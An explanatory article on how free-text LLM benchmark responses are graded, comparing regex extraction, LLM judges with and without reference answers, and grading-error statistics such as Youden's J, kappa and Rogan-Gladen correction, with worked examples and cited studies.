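# Grading an extracted answer or the whole response: how the grader's input changes measured model accuracy

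## How is a free-text response turned into a mark?

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed list of questions, usually paired with *reference answers* that its makers consider correct. Researchers put each question to a model, mark its response right or wrong, and publish the share marked right as the model's accuracy. Marking is trivial when the model can only pick a letter, but many benchmarks let it write freely, so someone or something has to read the text to mark it. People are too slow and too expensive to do this for thousands of questions and dozens of models. Researchers instead use a *rule-based checker*, a program that follows fixed rules, or an *LLM judge*, a second language model that decides whether the first one was right.

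Graders also differ in how much text they receive. Some get only the final answer, extracted beforehand, while others get the whole response. This choice can change a model's published accuracy and leaderboard rank even though its output is the same.

Benchmark makers could avoid free text altogether, but models then score lower. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the difference across 36 open-weight models. One way to avoid free text is to append each candidate answer to the question and take the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the models averaged 39.9% this way, against 62.0% when they could reason before stating an answer. Another way is to allow only the answer, in a fixed form. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the models averaged 43.1% this way, against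 73.6% when they could reason first. Models do better when they write out their reasoning, but that reasoning then surrounds the answer and can be long. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), one reasoning model's responses to about 4,000 university-level science and mathematics questions averaged 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) and often included intermediate results and second thoughts.

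### Finding the answer and comparing it

Grading a *response*, meaning everything the tested model writes for one question, takes two steps. First, an *extractor* (or parser), which can be a rule or a model, picks out a short string called the *extracted answer*. If it returns nothing, the response is *unparseable*. Second, the *comparison step* tests whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give an example of the difficulty in each step. In extraction, one model writes "The answer is X" where another writes "Answer: X". In comparison, a grader should treat "2.00" and "2$" as the same amount.

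Li and colleagues put the whole procedure into one expression:

V(H(Q, R), A)

Q is the question, R the response and A the reference answer. H determines what the grader receives, and V is the judgment, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In *extracted-answer grading*, H is an extraction function g(Q, R), for instance one that takes the contents of the last `\boxed{}` in the response, a typesetting command that models learn to put around a final answer. In *full-response grading*, H passes on the question and the whole response. Li and colleagues gave their graders the question in both cases, although the notation for extracted-answer grading seems to use Q only for extraction.

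This example shows where the arrangements differ. Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a train that covers 90 km in 1.5 hours, and the reference answer is 60 km/h. Response A converts the time to 90 minutes, gets a kilometre a minute, and ends "Final answer: 1 km/min". Response B divides 90 by 1.5 and gets 60 km/h, but ends "Final answer: 90 km/h".

Response A is correct. Response B is harder to judge, but Li and colleagues had their human annotators mark such cases wrong, so B is wrong by that convention. A pipeline that rejects A produces a *false negative*, a correct response marked wrong. One that accepts B produces a *false positive*.

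Four pipelines cover most of current practice:

| Pipeline | What finds the answer | What decides whether it is right | Reference answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction, rule comparison | A rule | A rule | Yes |
| Extraction, then an LLM judge | Usually a rule | An LLM judge, from the extracted answer | Yes |
| Full response with reference | The LLM judge | The same LLM judge | Yes |
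| Full response without reference | The LLM judge | The same LLM judge, from its own knowledge | No |

### Rules for both steps

The rule-based baseline of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues starts in the question itself. They add an instruction to conclude with "Final answer: X", and afterwards they search each response with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text:

`Final answer:\s*(.+)`

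The pattern matches the two words and the colon, skips any blank space, and captures what follows. The comparison rule depends on the task. Multiple-choice questions use exact match, so the captured letter must be the same as the reference letter. Questions about a passage use ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Mathematics questions use Math-Verify, a program that parses both expressions and tests whether they are equal.

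This process takes little compute and always gives the same text the same mark, but it is literal. On response A, the extractor correctly returns "1 km/min". Exact match then fails, and so does a checker that compares only the numbers, since 1 is not 60. This is a false negative caused entirely by the comparison step. If the response had ended with "so the train does 1 km/min", without the agreed phrase, it would have been unparseable and the comparison would never have run. Response B yields "90 km/h" and correctly fails, since the 60 in its derivation is not part of the extracted answer.

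### A rule to find the answer, a model to compare it

The second pipeline keeps the extractor but replaces the comparison rule with an LLM judge. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) grade mathematics problems this way in *R³-Bench*, a benchmark of how models divide a limited budget among several problems. Their Parse function looks for a boxed answer and returns either that answer or one of three error states: missing, malformed or unparsable. If Parse returns an answer, a separate Judge function compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The score is also zero if Parse returns an error state or if the judge crashes or times out. Because a zero can mean a wrong answer, a missing box or a software fault, Wang and colleagues log the failures separately.

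The evaluation software FlagEvalMM includes a judge prompt of the same type, with fields for the question, the standard answer and the `extracted_answer`. One of its worked examples is a multiple-choice question about the equation of an ellipse. The standard answer is "A", and the model's answer is the equation printed under option A, without the letter. The example gives this answer a grade of 1, meaning correct. A string comparison would have rejected it, and a judge could not have matched the equation to "A" without seeing the question.

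In the train example, this judge receives the question along with "60 km/h" and "1 km/min". If it can convert units, it correctly passes response A. It also correctly rejects "90 km/h".

### A judge that reads the whole response

Full-response grading does not use a separate extractor. The judge receives the question, the full response and the reference answer, and its instructions determine how it should treat the parts of the response that are not the answer.

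Those instructions vary widely. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who also use LLM judges, instruct them to pass a response only if its "final answer, disregarding any intermediate reasoning or explanation" is equivalent to the reference. A judge that follows this instruction will pass response A and fail response B, as it would if given only the extracted answers. The judge is still extracting an answer, but nobody can inspect that step.

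Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a looser method in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had trained models to sound warmer and wanted to count factual errors in chatty replies that seldom contain a labelled final answer. They told their judge, GPT-4o, to consider the entire reply and mark it correct if "ANY part" of it agreed with the reference answer, and incorrect only if it matched a listed wrong answer or directly contradicted the right one. Response B meets both conditions, because its derivation agrees with 60 km/h and its last line contradicts it. The prompt has no rule for which condition takes precedence, so a lenient reading would mark B correct, which is a false positive. Two of the researchers checked 235 of the judge's marks against their own, and the judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. But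 they graded by the same criteria as the judge, so the check shows that the judge applied the criteria much as a person would, not whether the criteria are too generous.

Of the two train responses, rules for both steps pass neither, extraction followed by a competent LLM judge passes one, and the lenient full-response judge passes both. *Measured accuracy*, the share of responses that a pipeline marks correct, is therefore 0%, 50% or 100% depending on the pipeline, while the share that are actually correct is 50%. If one model had written A and another B, only the 50% pipeline would have given the two models different scores.

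### The SimpleQA grader

A grader that reads the whole response need not be lenient. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. Its grader, a prompted ChatGPT model, receives the question, a "gold target" (the reference answer) and the predicted answer, which is the tested model's whole response with no extraction step. The grader returns one of three letters, for correct, incorrect or not attempted.

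A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if any statement in it contradicts the reference answer, even a hedged one. It is not attempted if it neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates these grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst in a full sentence and gives the minutes of his goals is correct. One that names Weghorst but adds "I think van Dijk scored" is incorrect. One that advises the user to look up the answer is not attempted.

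Much of the prompt consists of finer rulings:

- Hedging does no harm by itself. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha", followed by an admission of doubt, is a correct answer about Barack Obama's children. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is not.
- A number must be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference. If that is 120k, then 124k and 115k pass and 113k fails, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted.
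- A response may leave out what the question already implies, such as the unit. The example for this ruling accepts "1.75" where the reference is 1.73 m, which sits badly with the ruling on significant figures.

Response B fails under the contradiction rule because it contains 60 km/h but also a contradictory 90 km/h. Response A should pass because the judge is supposed to consider only meaning, although none of the examples involves converting a unit. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with two of the marks, but they did not formally study the grader.

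A model's accuracy depends on how the third grade, "not attempted", is counted. In SimpleQA's 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude left 35.0% unattempted, against 1.0% for GPT-4o, and of the questions each model did attempt, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 39%. Scoring also varies on a later version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses a grading prompt from Google with the same three outcomes. Google combines the grades into a single harmonic mean, while Epoch reports the share of questions answered correctly and encourages the models to guess.

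### Humanity's Last Exam: extraction inside the judge

The original grader of Humanity's Last Exam mixes the two arrangements. The benchmark, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced, has 2,500 expert-written questions. The tested model must set out its response under three headings: explanation, answer and confidence. A simple rule could pick out the answer line. Phan and colleagues instead send the entire response, with the question and the reference answer, to OpenAI's o3-mini, and force its output into four fields:

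1. `extracted_final_answer`: the "final exact answer" from the response, or "None" if there is none.
2. `reasoning`: why that answer does or does not match the reference. The judge must "not attempt to solve the problem" and must not argue for any other answer.
3. `correct`: "yes" for a match, or for a number "within a small margin of error", and "no" for any inconsistency, ambiguity or non-equivalence.
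4. `confidence`: the confidence that the tested model stated, or 100 if it stated none.

A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so the judge's extracted answer is fixed before it gives a verdict. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind *Humanity's Last Exam*, accordingly describes o3-mini on its page for the benchmark as an "automatic extractor and judge". In the notation above, H passes on the whole response, and V starts by applying g.

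This is more forgiving than a regular expression, because the judge can find an answer in any layout. It is also less strict than true extraction, because the judge can see the reference answer while deciding what to extract. For response B, the judge should extract "90 km/h" and rule "no", but it could disregard its instructions and extract the 60 km/h in the derivation, which matches the reference. When a model reasons in a separate channel, Wang and colleagues use a second call to collect the final mathematics answers from the reasoning, and this call receives neither the original problems nor the reference answers. In a hand check of 300 such calls across all their domains, every answer came from material already in the reasoning.

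Comparing two answers can be difficult even though the grader is barred from solving the problem. In the example that accompanies the prompt, the reference answer is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) and the response gives cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). Recognizing that the two are equal takes a half-angle identity. Scale AI warns that other judges and prompts could give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision, and asks anyone who runs the benchmark to document the judge and prompt they use. For example, the independent tester Artificial Analysis describes its grader for these questions as an LLM equality checker with a small tolerance for numbers.

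Grading errors could also affect which questions entered the benchmark. Phan and colleagues admitted an exact-answer question only if GPT-4o judged that every model they tried had answered it wrongly. If GPT-4o marked a correct answer wrong, a question that a model had answered correctly could be admitted. In their instructions, the organisers told human reviewers about such false negatives and asked them to check again whether the model had really failed.

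Another way to combine rules and a model is to run the rules first and call the model only when they can't parse a response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with a small trained classifier. If a fifth of the responses are unparseable, the classifier's computing cost is a fifth of what it would be if it graded every response. This doesn't help with Response A in the train example, which parses but fails the comparison rule, so the classifier never receives it.

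### Judging without a reference answer

The last pipeline drops A, leaving V(H(Q, R)). It suits properties that a reader can find in the text itself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, documents a template of this type for Inspect, its evaluation software. The judge receives the task and the whole submission, and must decide whether the response reinforces the user's stated belief instead of giving accurate information. The template has no slot for a reference answer. Its grades are still "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT", although they record whether the model flattered the user. Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar judge for harmful requests, with a yes-or-no question on whether the response starts to answer or shows "willingness to answer". A "yes" does not indicate whether the answer would be any good.

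Correctness is harder to judge, because the judge has to work out the missing answer itself. For the train, it must first calculate 60 km/h, then recognise 1 km/min as the same speed and notice that the last line of response B drops the result reached earlier. A current model will manage that. When the judge cannot solve a question, it has little to go on except how convincing the response looks, and a whole response contains much more material that could persuade it than an extracted answer does.

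## How do grading errors distort an accuracy figure?

Three numbers determine the accuracy that a pipeline reports for a benchmark. Let p be the true accuracy, the share of responses that are correct. Let FN be the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that the pipeline marks wrong, and FP the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that it marks right. The pipeline then passes a share 1 − FN of the correct responses and a share FP of the wrong ones:

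measured accuracy = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a rule-based checker that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones gives a measured accuracy of 72%. An LLM judge that rejects 2% of correct responses but accepts 20% of wrong ones gives 82.4% (78.4% from correct responses plus 4% from wrong ones).

The judge's figure is closer to the true accuracy, partly because its two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel out at this accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 30%, the same judge reports 43.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes sign at a true accuracy of FP / (FP + FN), where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates. For this judge that is 91%, so it overrates every model below 91%, and the weakest models most. A checker that makes only false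 negative errors underrates every model.

### How errors shrink the distance between models

Collecting the terms that contain p gives a more useful form:

measured accuracy = FP + Jp, where J = 1 − FN − FP

J is Youden's index, a measure from the study of diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to correctness. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that J is the slope of the line that connects true and measured accuracy. If a grader has the same error rates for two models, FP cancels when one measured score is subtracted from the other, so the measured gap between the models is J times the true gap.

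The checker above has a J of 0.90 and the judge 0.78. A true gap of 10 points becomes 9 points under the checker and 7.8 under the judge. The checker is therefore better for comparing models, although its figure for the single model was further from the true accuracy. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. To separate models at 80% and 70% with the same confidence, a benchmark graded by this judge needs roughly one and a half times as many questions as one graded without error.

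Graders with very different error rates can give a model similar scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors in the training of language models, cites a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. At these rates, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 71.7% with the checker and 73.8% with the judge. But J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge, so the judge would halve every measured gap between models.

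### When the errors differ between models

The expected ranking stays correct as long as J is positive and the error rates are the same for every model, but it can change when the rates differ. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time but often ignores the requested answer format, so the checker rejects 15% of its correct responses. Another model is right 75% of the time, and the checker rejects only 2% of its correct responses. With no false positives, the better model scores 68% and the worse one 73.5%. The order flips once the better model's false negative rate passes about 8%. If the checker rejected 15% of both models' correct responses, they would score 68% and 63.8%, which is much too low but in the right order.

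Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge model reversed the ranking of two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. In a labelled sample, the judge had marked about 25% of Gemma's correct responses wrong, compared with 1% of Qwen's. A second judge also reversed the order.

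Fiedler's grading task was unusually hard. The judge saw each response without its final answer letter and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A response with weak reasoning but the right letter could therefore count as a false negative. Ordinary grading should produce fewer errors, but they can still be uneven.

There is also evidence that a crude but consistent grader can rank models well. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automatic grading of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One automatic grader accepted any response that contained a reference answer. Its marks often differed from the human ones, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about the same as when GPT-4 Turbo was the grader. However, the models ranged from Llama-2 7B to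 GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps in accuracy were probably too wide for somewhat uneven grading errors to change the ranking. Models near the top of a leaderboard are usually closer in accuracy.

### Why agreement with people can mislead

Researchers often support their choice of judge by reporting how often its marks agree with human ones. If most responses are correct, false positives have little effect on this figure, because they can occur only on the few wrong responses. The following table compares three invented graders, with agreement calculated for a sample in which 90% of responses are correct.

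| Grader | FN | FP | Agreement | Kappa, 90% correct | Kappa, 50% correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient judge | 2% | 60% | 92.2% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Strict checker | 10% | 0% | 91.0% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lenient judge has the highest agreement although it passes most wrong responses. Even a program that never reads anything reaches 90%.

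Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall share of right and wrong marks:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the sample, people mark 90% of responses right and the lenient judge marks 94.2% right. They would agree on 85.4% of responses by chance, and they agree on 92.2%. That is 6.8 points above chance out of a possible 14.6, which gives a kappa of 0.47. The strict checker has a kappa of 0.64, and the grader that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

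Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. The strict checker's kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.90 when half the responses are correct, even though its error rates have not changed. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one label dominates and kappa collapses even though the graders largely agree. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend J, or balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses violate a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Neither J nor kappa shows whether a judge treats all models alike, so the labelled sample has to include responses from every model.

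Thakur and colleagues found that some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of responses but still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human score. When Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was above 0.8, the two scores were within about 5 points of each other. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges that had to pick the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.31. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 96.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84.

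### What to do with unparseable responses

A pipeline with a separate extractor also needs a policy for responses it can't parse, for instance because the model ignored the format or ran out of space. Recent papers count such responses as wrong, drop them from the denominator, or replace them with a random choice.

Suppose model X answers 1,000 questions with ten options each. The extractor finds an answer in 900 responses, and 720 of those are right. Model Y always follows the format and gets 750 right.

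| Policy | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 720 / 1,000 = 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Drop | 720 / 900 = 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Replace with a random option | (720 + 10) / 1,000 = 73.0% on average | 75.0% |

X leads only if the researchers drop the 100 unparseable responses. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on how many of those responses contain a correct answer. If X was right as often in those responses as in the rest, its true accuracy is 80%, and counting them all as wrong gives a false negative rate of 10%. If they all broke off before reaching an answer, its true accuracy is 72%, and dropping them inflates its score by excluding questions it failed to finish.

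*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unparseable answers and software errors as wrong. Its reasons are that the model produced no correct answer and that every score should have the same denominator. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026), a benchmark for audio models, counts a completed but unparseable response as wrong, but excludes software errors and missing outputs and reports them separately. Excluding these failures seems fairer, since a failed connection is not evidence of what the model knows.

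*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, excludes parse failures but also reports results with them counted as wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does the same for simulated survey answers, because invalid responses may not be a random subset. Models may well produce more invalid responses on hard questions, in which case excluding them would raise the score.

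The random choice is common in multiple-choice tests. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) tries two patterns and, if both fail, picks an option at random. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes this fallback as standard, but instead matches the last sentence of the response to the most similar option. A random choice gives every question an answer, but it also credits a model for answers it never gave. With four options instead of ten, X would gain 2.5 points instead of 1. The method also adds noise between runs and does not work for open questions, which have no options to draw from.

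The choice of policy for unparseable responses can change accuracy by no more than the share of responses that are unparseable. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extracted an answer from 98.7% of responses, so the choice could change its overall accuracy by at most 1.3 points. But an average can hide large differences between models. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), models sorted 38,377 documents into sixteen categories. Responses were unparseable for 9 documents with gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 with Mistral 7B. Dropping the affected documents raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points.

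### Correcting the figure with a human-labelled sample

If the error rates are known, anyone can run the formula backwards:

estimated p = (measured accuracy − FP) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. People first label a sample of responses that the judge has also marked. The share of correct responses that the judge rejected estimates FN, and the share of wrong responses that it accepted estimates FP. If the judge rejected 2 of 100 correct responses and accepted 20 of 100 wrong ones, its score of 82.4% becomes (82.4 − 20) / 0.78 = 80%.

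The estimate is uncertain because both the benchmark and the labelled sample are finite. With 1,000 benchmark responses, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about ±4.6 points, which is wider than the bias the correction removes. The interval would be only slightly wider, about ±5.5 points, if people graded 200 random responses and no judge were used.

The correction is therefore worth the effort only if the judge is good. When the two error rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that J must be above about 0.71; otherwise, human grading alone is more precise. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

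A low J makes the correction unstable because dividing by a small number magnifies every sampling error. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's responses, and the corrected interval for Gemma ran from 0% to 100%. Having too few labels of one kind can also make the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three negative labels for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A corrected rate is negative whenever the estimated FP is higher than the measured rate.

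Because labelling is expensive, researchers comparing models may want to estimate the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for the others. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the models differ in accuracy, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for each. If the rates differ, the correction can make the comparison less accurate. Using shared rates divides the measured gap by J, so a gap in the wrong direction keeps its direction and grows. In the biology test, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's grades put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points.

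Using separate error rates for each model would correct the reversal in the invented example above, because 68 / 0.85 = 80 and 73.5 / 0.98 = 75. This requires enough labels for every model. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the human-graded accuracy of a sample of each model's responses. It then adjusts that figure by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test set and on the sample. When J is low, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true gap of 4.8 points was outside that interval.

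## Why do extraction rules miss or misread answers?

Correcting a score afterwards requires human labels for every model, so it helps to know where the errors come from. In a pipeline with a separate extractor, many arise before the comparison step. A model can word an answer in many ways, and an extraction rule covers only those its author foresaw. The rule can miss the answer and return nothing, or misread the response and return an answer the model did not choose. Misses are easy to count because the output is empty, but a misread answer looks like any other unless someone checks it against the response.

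### Six ways to lose an answer

Suppose a question asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, with the options A. 0 °C, B. 100 °C, C. 212 °C and D. 373 °C. The reference answer is B. Each of these invented responses causes a different problem:

| Problem | Response | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected wrapping | `The answer is $\boxed{\text{B}}$.` | A rule that needs a bare letter after "is" returns nothing |
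| Option text instead of the letter | The answer is 100 °C. | A rule that takes the last single capital letter returns C |
| Earlier candidate | In kelvin, the answer is D. In Celsius it must be B. | A rule that looks for "the answer is" returns D |
| Self-correction | The answer is C. Wait, 212 is the Fahrenheit figure, so I choose B. | A rule that looks for "the answer is" returns C |
| Contradictory answers | Water boils at 100 °C. Answer: A. | Most rules return A, although the reasoning supports B |
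| Cut-off text | It can't be A, because ice melts at that temperature. That leaves | A rule that takes the last single capital letter returns A |

Bold type causes the same problem as LaTeX because the asterisks that mark it in plain text come between the expected phrase and the letter. A separate fault occurs when a rule extracts the right answer but the comparison step rejects its notation.

When a pattern matches several times, the rule must pick one match. Taking the last one often handles self-correction, since a correction tends to come after the original answer. This fails if the model words the correction differently from the original answer, as in the table.

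Even a careful reader would struggle to identify the final answer in a response that contradicts itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) gives the example of a response that places most Venus figurines in Europe, which was option A, but ends with "Answer: B. Africa". In another response, about a cubic function, the model called each of the four options correct. The study's human annotators could label such responses as having no valid answer, but few extraction rules have an equivalent label.

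Researchers often reduce misses by trying several patterns in turn. For the word problems of GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks first for a number after four hash signs, then for a boxed number, then for "the answer is", and finally takes the last number that stands alone. This left fewer than 0.1% of responses unparseable. But a low unparseable rate doesn't show that the rules extracted each response's final answer. Almost every response to a word problem contains a number, so the last rule nearly always finds one, and that number might come from a check or an intermediate step. On MATH, a harder problem set, most extraction failures came from responses without the required box.

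An extraction rule can't recover an answer that the model never reached. Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy on basic arithmetic fell from 72% to 44% when they limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens. *GEMS* (2026) separates this problem from extractor faults in a test on 50 GSM8K problems. It counts a response as correct if the response clearly contains the right answer but the extraction pattern missed it, and as wrong if the response reached the 8,000-token limit without a final answer. The final counts took three rounds of review, which would be impractical for a large benchmark.

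### The same outputs under different rules

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, measured how much the choice of rule matters. They tested five open reasoning models: three sizes of Qwen3, and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, here called R1-Llama and R1-Qwen3. The main test was MMLU, with four options per question. They used five rules:

- *strict-match* needs a set phrase, such as "The answer is X".
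- *flexible-extract* looks for a letter in parentheses, such as "(C)", near the end of the text.
- *answer-is-correct* extends strict-match with other wordings, such as "X is the answer".
- *last-extract* takes the last capital letter from A to D that stands alone.
- *instructed-format* adds a request to the prompt for a field such as `"answer": "C"`, and then searches for that field.

Jo and colleagues adapted the first two rules from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source toolkit. All five rules take the last match, and a response with no match counts as wrong. Four of the rules are applied to the same outputs. The other, instructed-format, changes the prompt, so its scores also reflect any effect of the new prompt on the model.

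In one response from Qwen3-32B, the model wrote its final answer in LaTeX and gave the option's text instead of its letter. Only flexible-extract identified the answer correctly. Strict-match found nothing, and answer-is-correct took an answer from the model's earlier thinking instead of the final one. Instructed-format found the LaTeX box but returned the option text, which does not match a letter. Last-extract returned C, which was a unit of measurement in the option text.

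The choice of rule also changed how the models ranked. Among the three Qwen3 models, the 8B model came first under strict-match and flexible-extract but last under answer-is-correct, where the 14B model led. Their scores were close under the best rule for each, at 83.8% for the 14B model and 82.1% for the other two. Jo and colleagues' proposed fix, Answer Regeneration, has the model restate its answer in a second call. They blame the rules for the unexpected rankings because the three models rank by size under this method.

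On other benchmarks, the gaps were much larger. These are the scores of two of the models on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K:

| Rule | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen3 | GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | GSM8K, R1-Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| flexible-extract | 47.2% | 41.3% | 33.3% | 85.1% |
| answer-is-correct | 68.4% | 53.5% | 89.6% | 83.4% |
| last-extract | 66.8% | 45.3% | – | – |
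| instructed-format | 52.6% | 49.7% | 93.5% | 85.8% |

On GSM8K, R1-Qwen3 leads by 52 points under flexible-extract and trails by 6 under answer-is-correct. Qwen3-32B's strict-match score of 3% would at least raise suspicion, because it is implausibly low for school-level word problems. A score of 52.6% on MMLU-Pro looks plausible, but the same model scores 72.1% under the toolkit's own MMLU-Pro rule.

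A rule may also depend on the prompt it was written for. Artificial Analysis reported 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, but Jo and colleagues got 63.0% when they applied the firm's extraction rule in their own set-up. Part of the gap may come from the firm's more detailed prompts, which could have improved the answers as well as their format.

Extraction rules can also misread answers to questions that ask for the false statement. A response may label several options correct before giving the false one as its answer, and a pattern that matches the word "correct" can extract any of those options instead.

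### Answers from unfinished reasoning

Jo and colleagues capped each output at 4,096 tokens. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's MMLU outputs ended before the model finished reasoning, mostly because it had started to repeat itself. For these outputs, they used whichever extraction rule gave the model its highest overall score.

For three of the models, that rule was answer-is-correct, which found no answer in 31% to 55% of the unfinished outputs. The rules that look only for letters almost always found one. Last-extract returned an answer for 96% of Qwen3-8B's unfinished outputs, and 42% of the outputs were marked correct. Flexible-extract returned an answer for 92% of R1-Llama's unfinished outputs, but only 27% were marked correct, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

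Credit for unfinished outputs can affect a close comparison. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tie at 82.1% when each is graded with its best extraction rule. But unfinished outputs make up 6.2% of the 8B model's outputs and add about 2.6 points to its score, compared with 1.0 point for the 32B model. If all unfinished outputs counted as wrong, the 32B model would lead by 81.1% to 79.5%.

### Training a model to extract

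Researchers can train a model to find the answer instead of writing more patterns. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *xFinder* after comparing three evaluation toolkits. Llama 3 8B had a measured accuracy of 80.3% on GSM8K with the patterns in the LM Evaluation Harness, 77.0% with those in OpenCompass and 2.2% with those in UltraEval.

Yu and colleagues collected responses from more than ten models and labelled the final answer in each. GPT-4 labelled each of the 26,900 training examples twice, and people relabelled the mathematics questions and any response on which the two labels differed. People labelled the test data in two rounds. Yu and colleagues then trained 19 small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model receives the question, the response and the permitted answers, and returns one of those answers or "[No valid answer]".

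The hardest test used eleven tasks that were absent from the training data, and its prompts did not ask for a fixed closing sentence. *Extraction accuracy* is the share of responses from which a method extracted the right answer, and *judgment accuracy* is the share it then marked correctly:

| Method | Extraction accuracy | Judgment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval | 39.8% | 70.0% |
| LM Evaluation Harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
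| OpenCompass | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The toolkits' judgment accuracy is much higher than their extraction accuracy because an extraction error often does not change the grade of a wrong response. If the reference answer is B, the model chose A, and the rule extracts C or nothing, the response is still correctly marked wrong. But if the model chose B, any misreading causes a correct response to be marked wrong. The same extractor can therefore lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's.

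The toolkits did better on another test set, where the prompts asked models to end with "The answer is" followed by their answer. On that set, the LM Evaluation Harness extracted 81.1% of answers correctly, although the tasks were also different.

GPT-4, given only a prompt, extracted 69.6% of answers correctly on the hardest test. This comparison favours xFinder, because its training labels followed the same conventions as the test labels. It is also out of date, because much cheaper general-purpose models now extract answers far more accurately.

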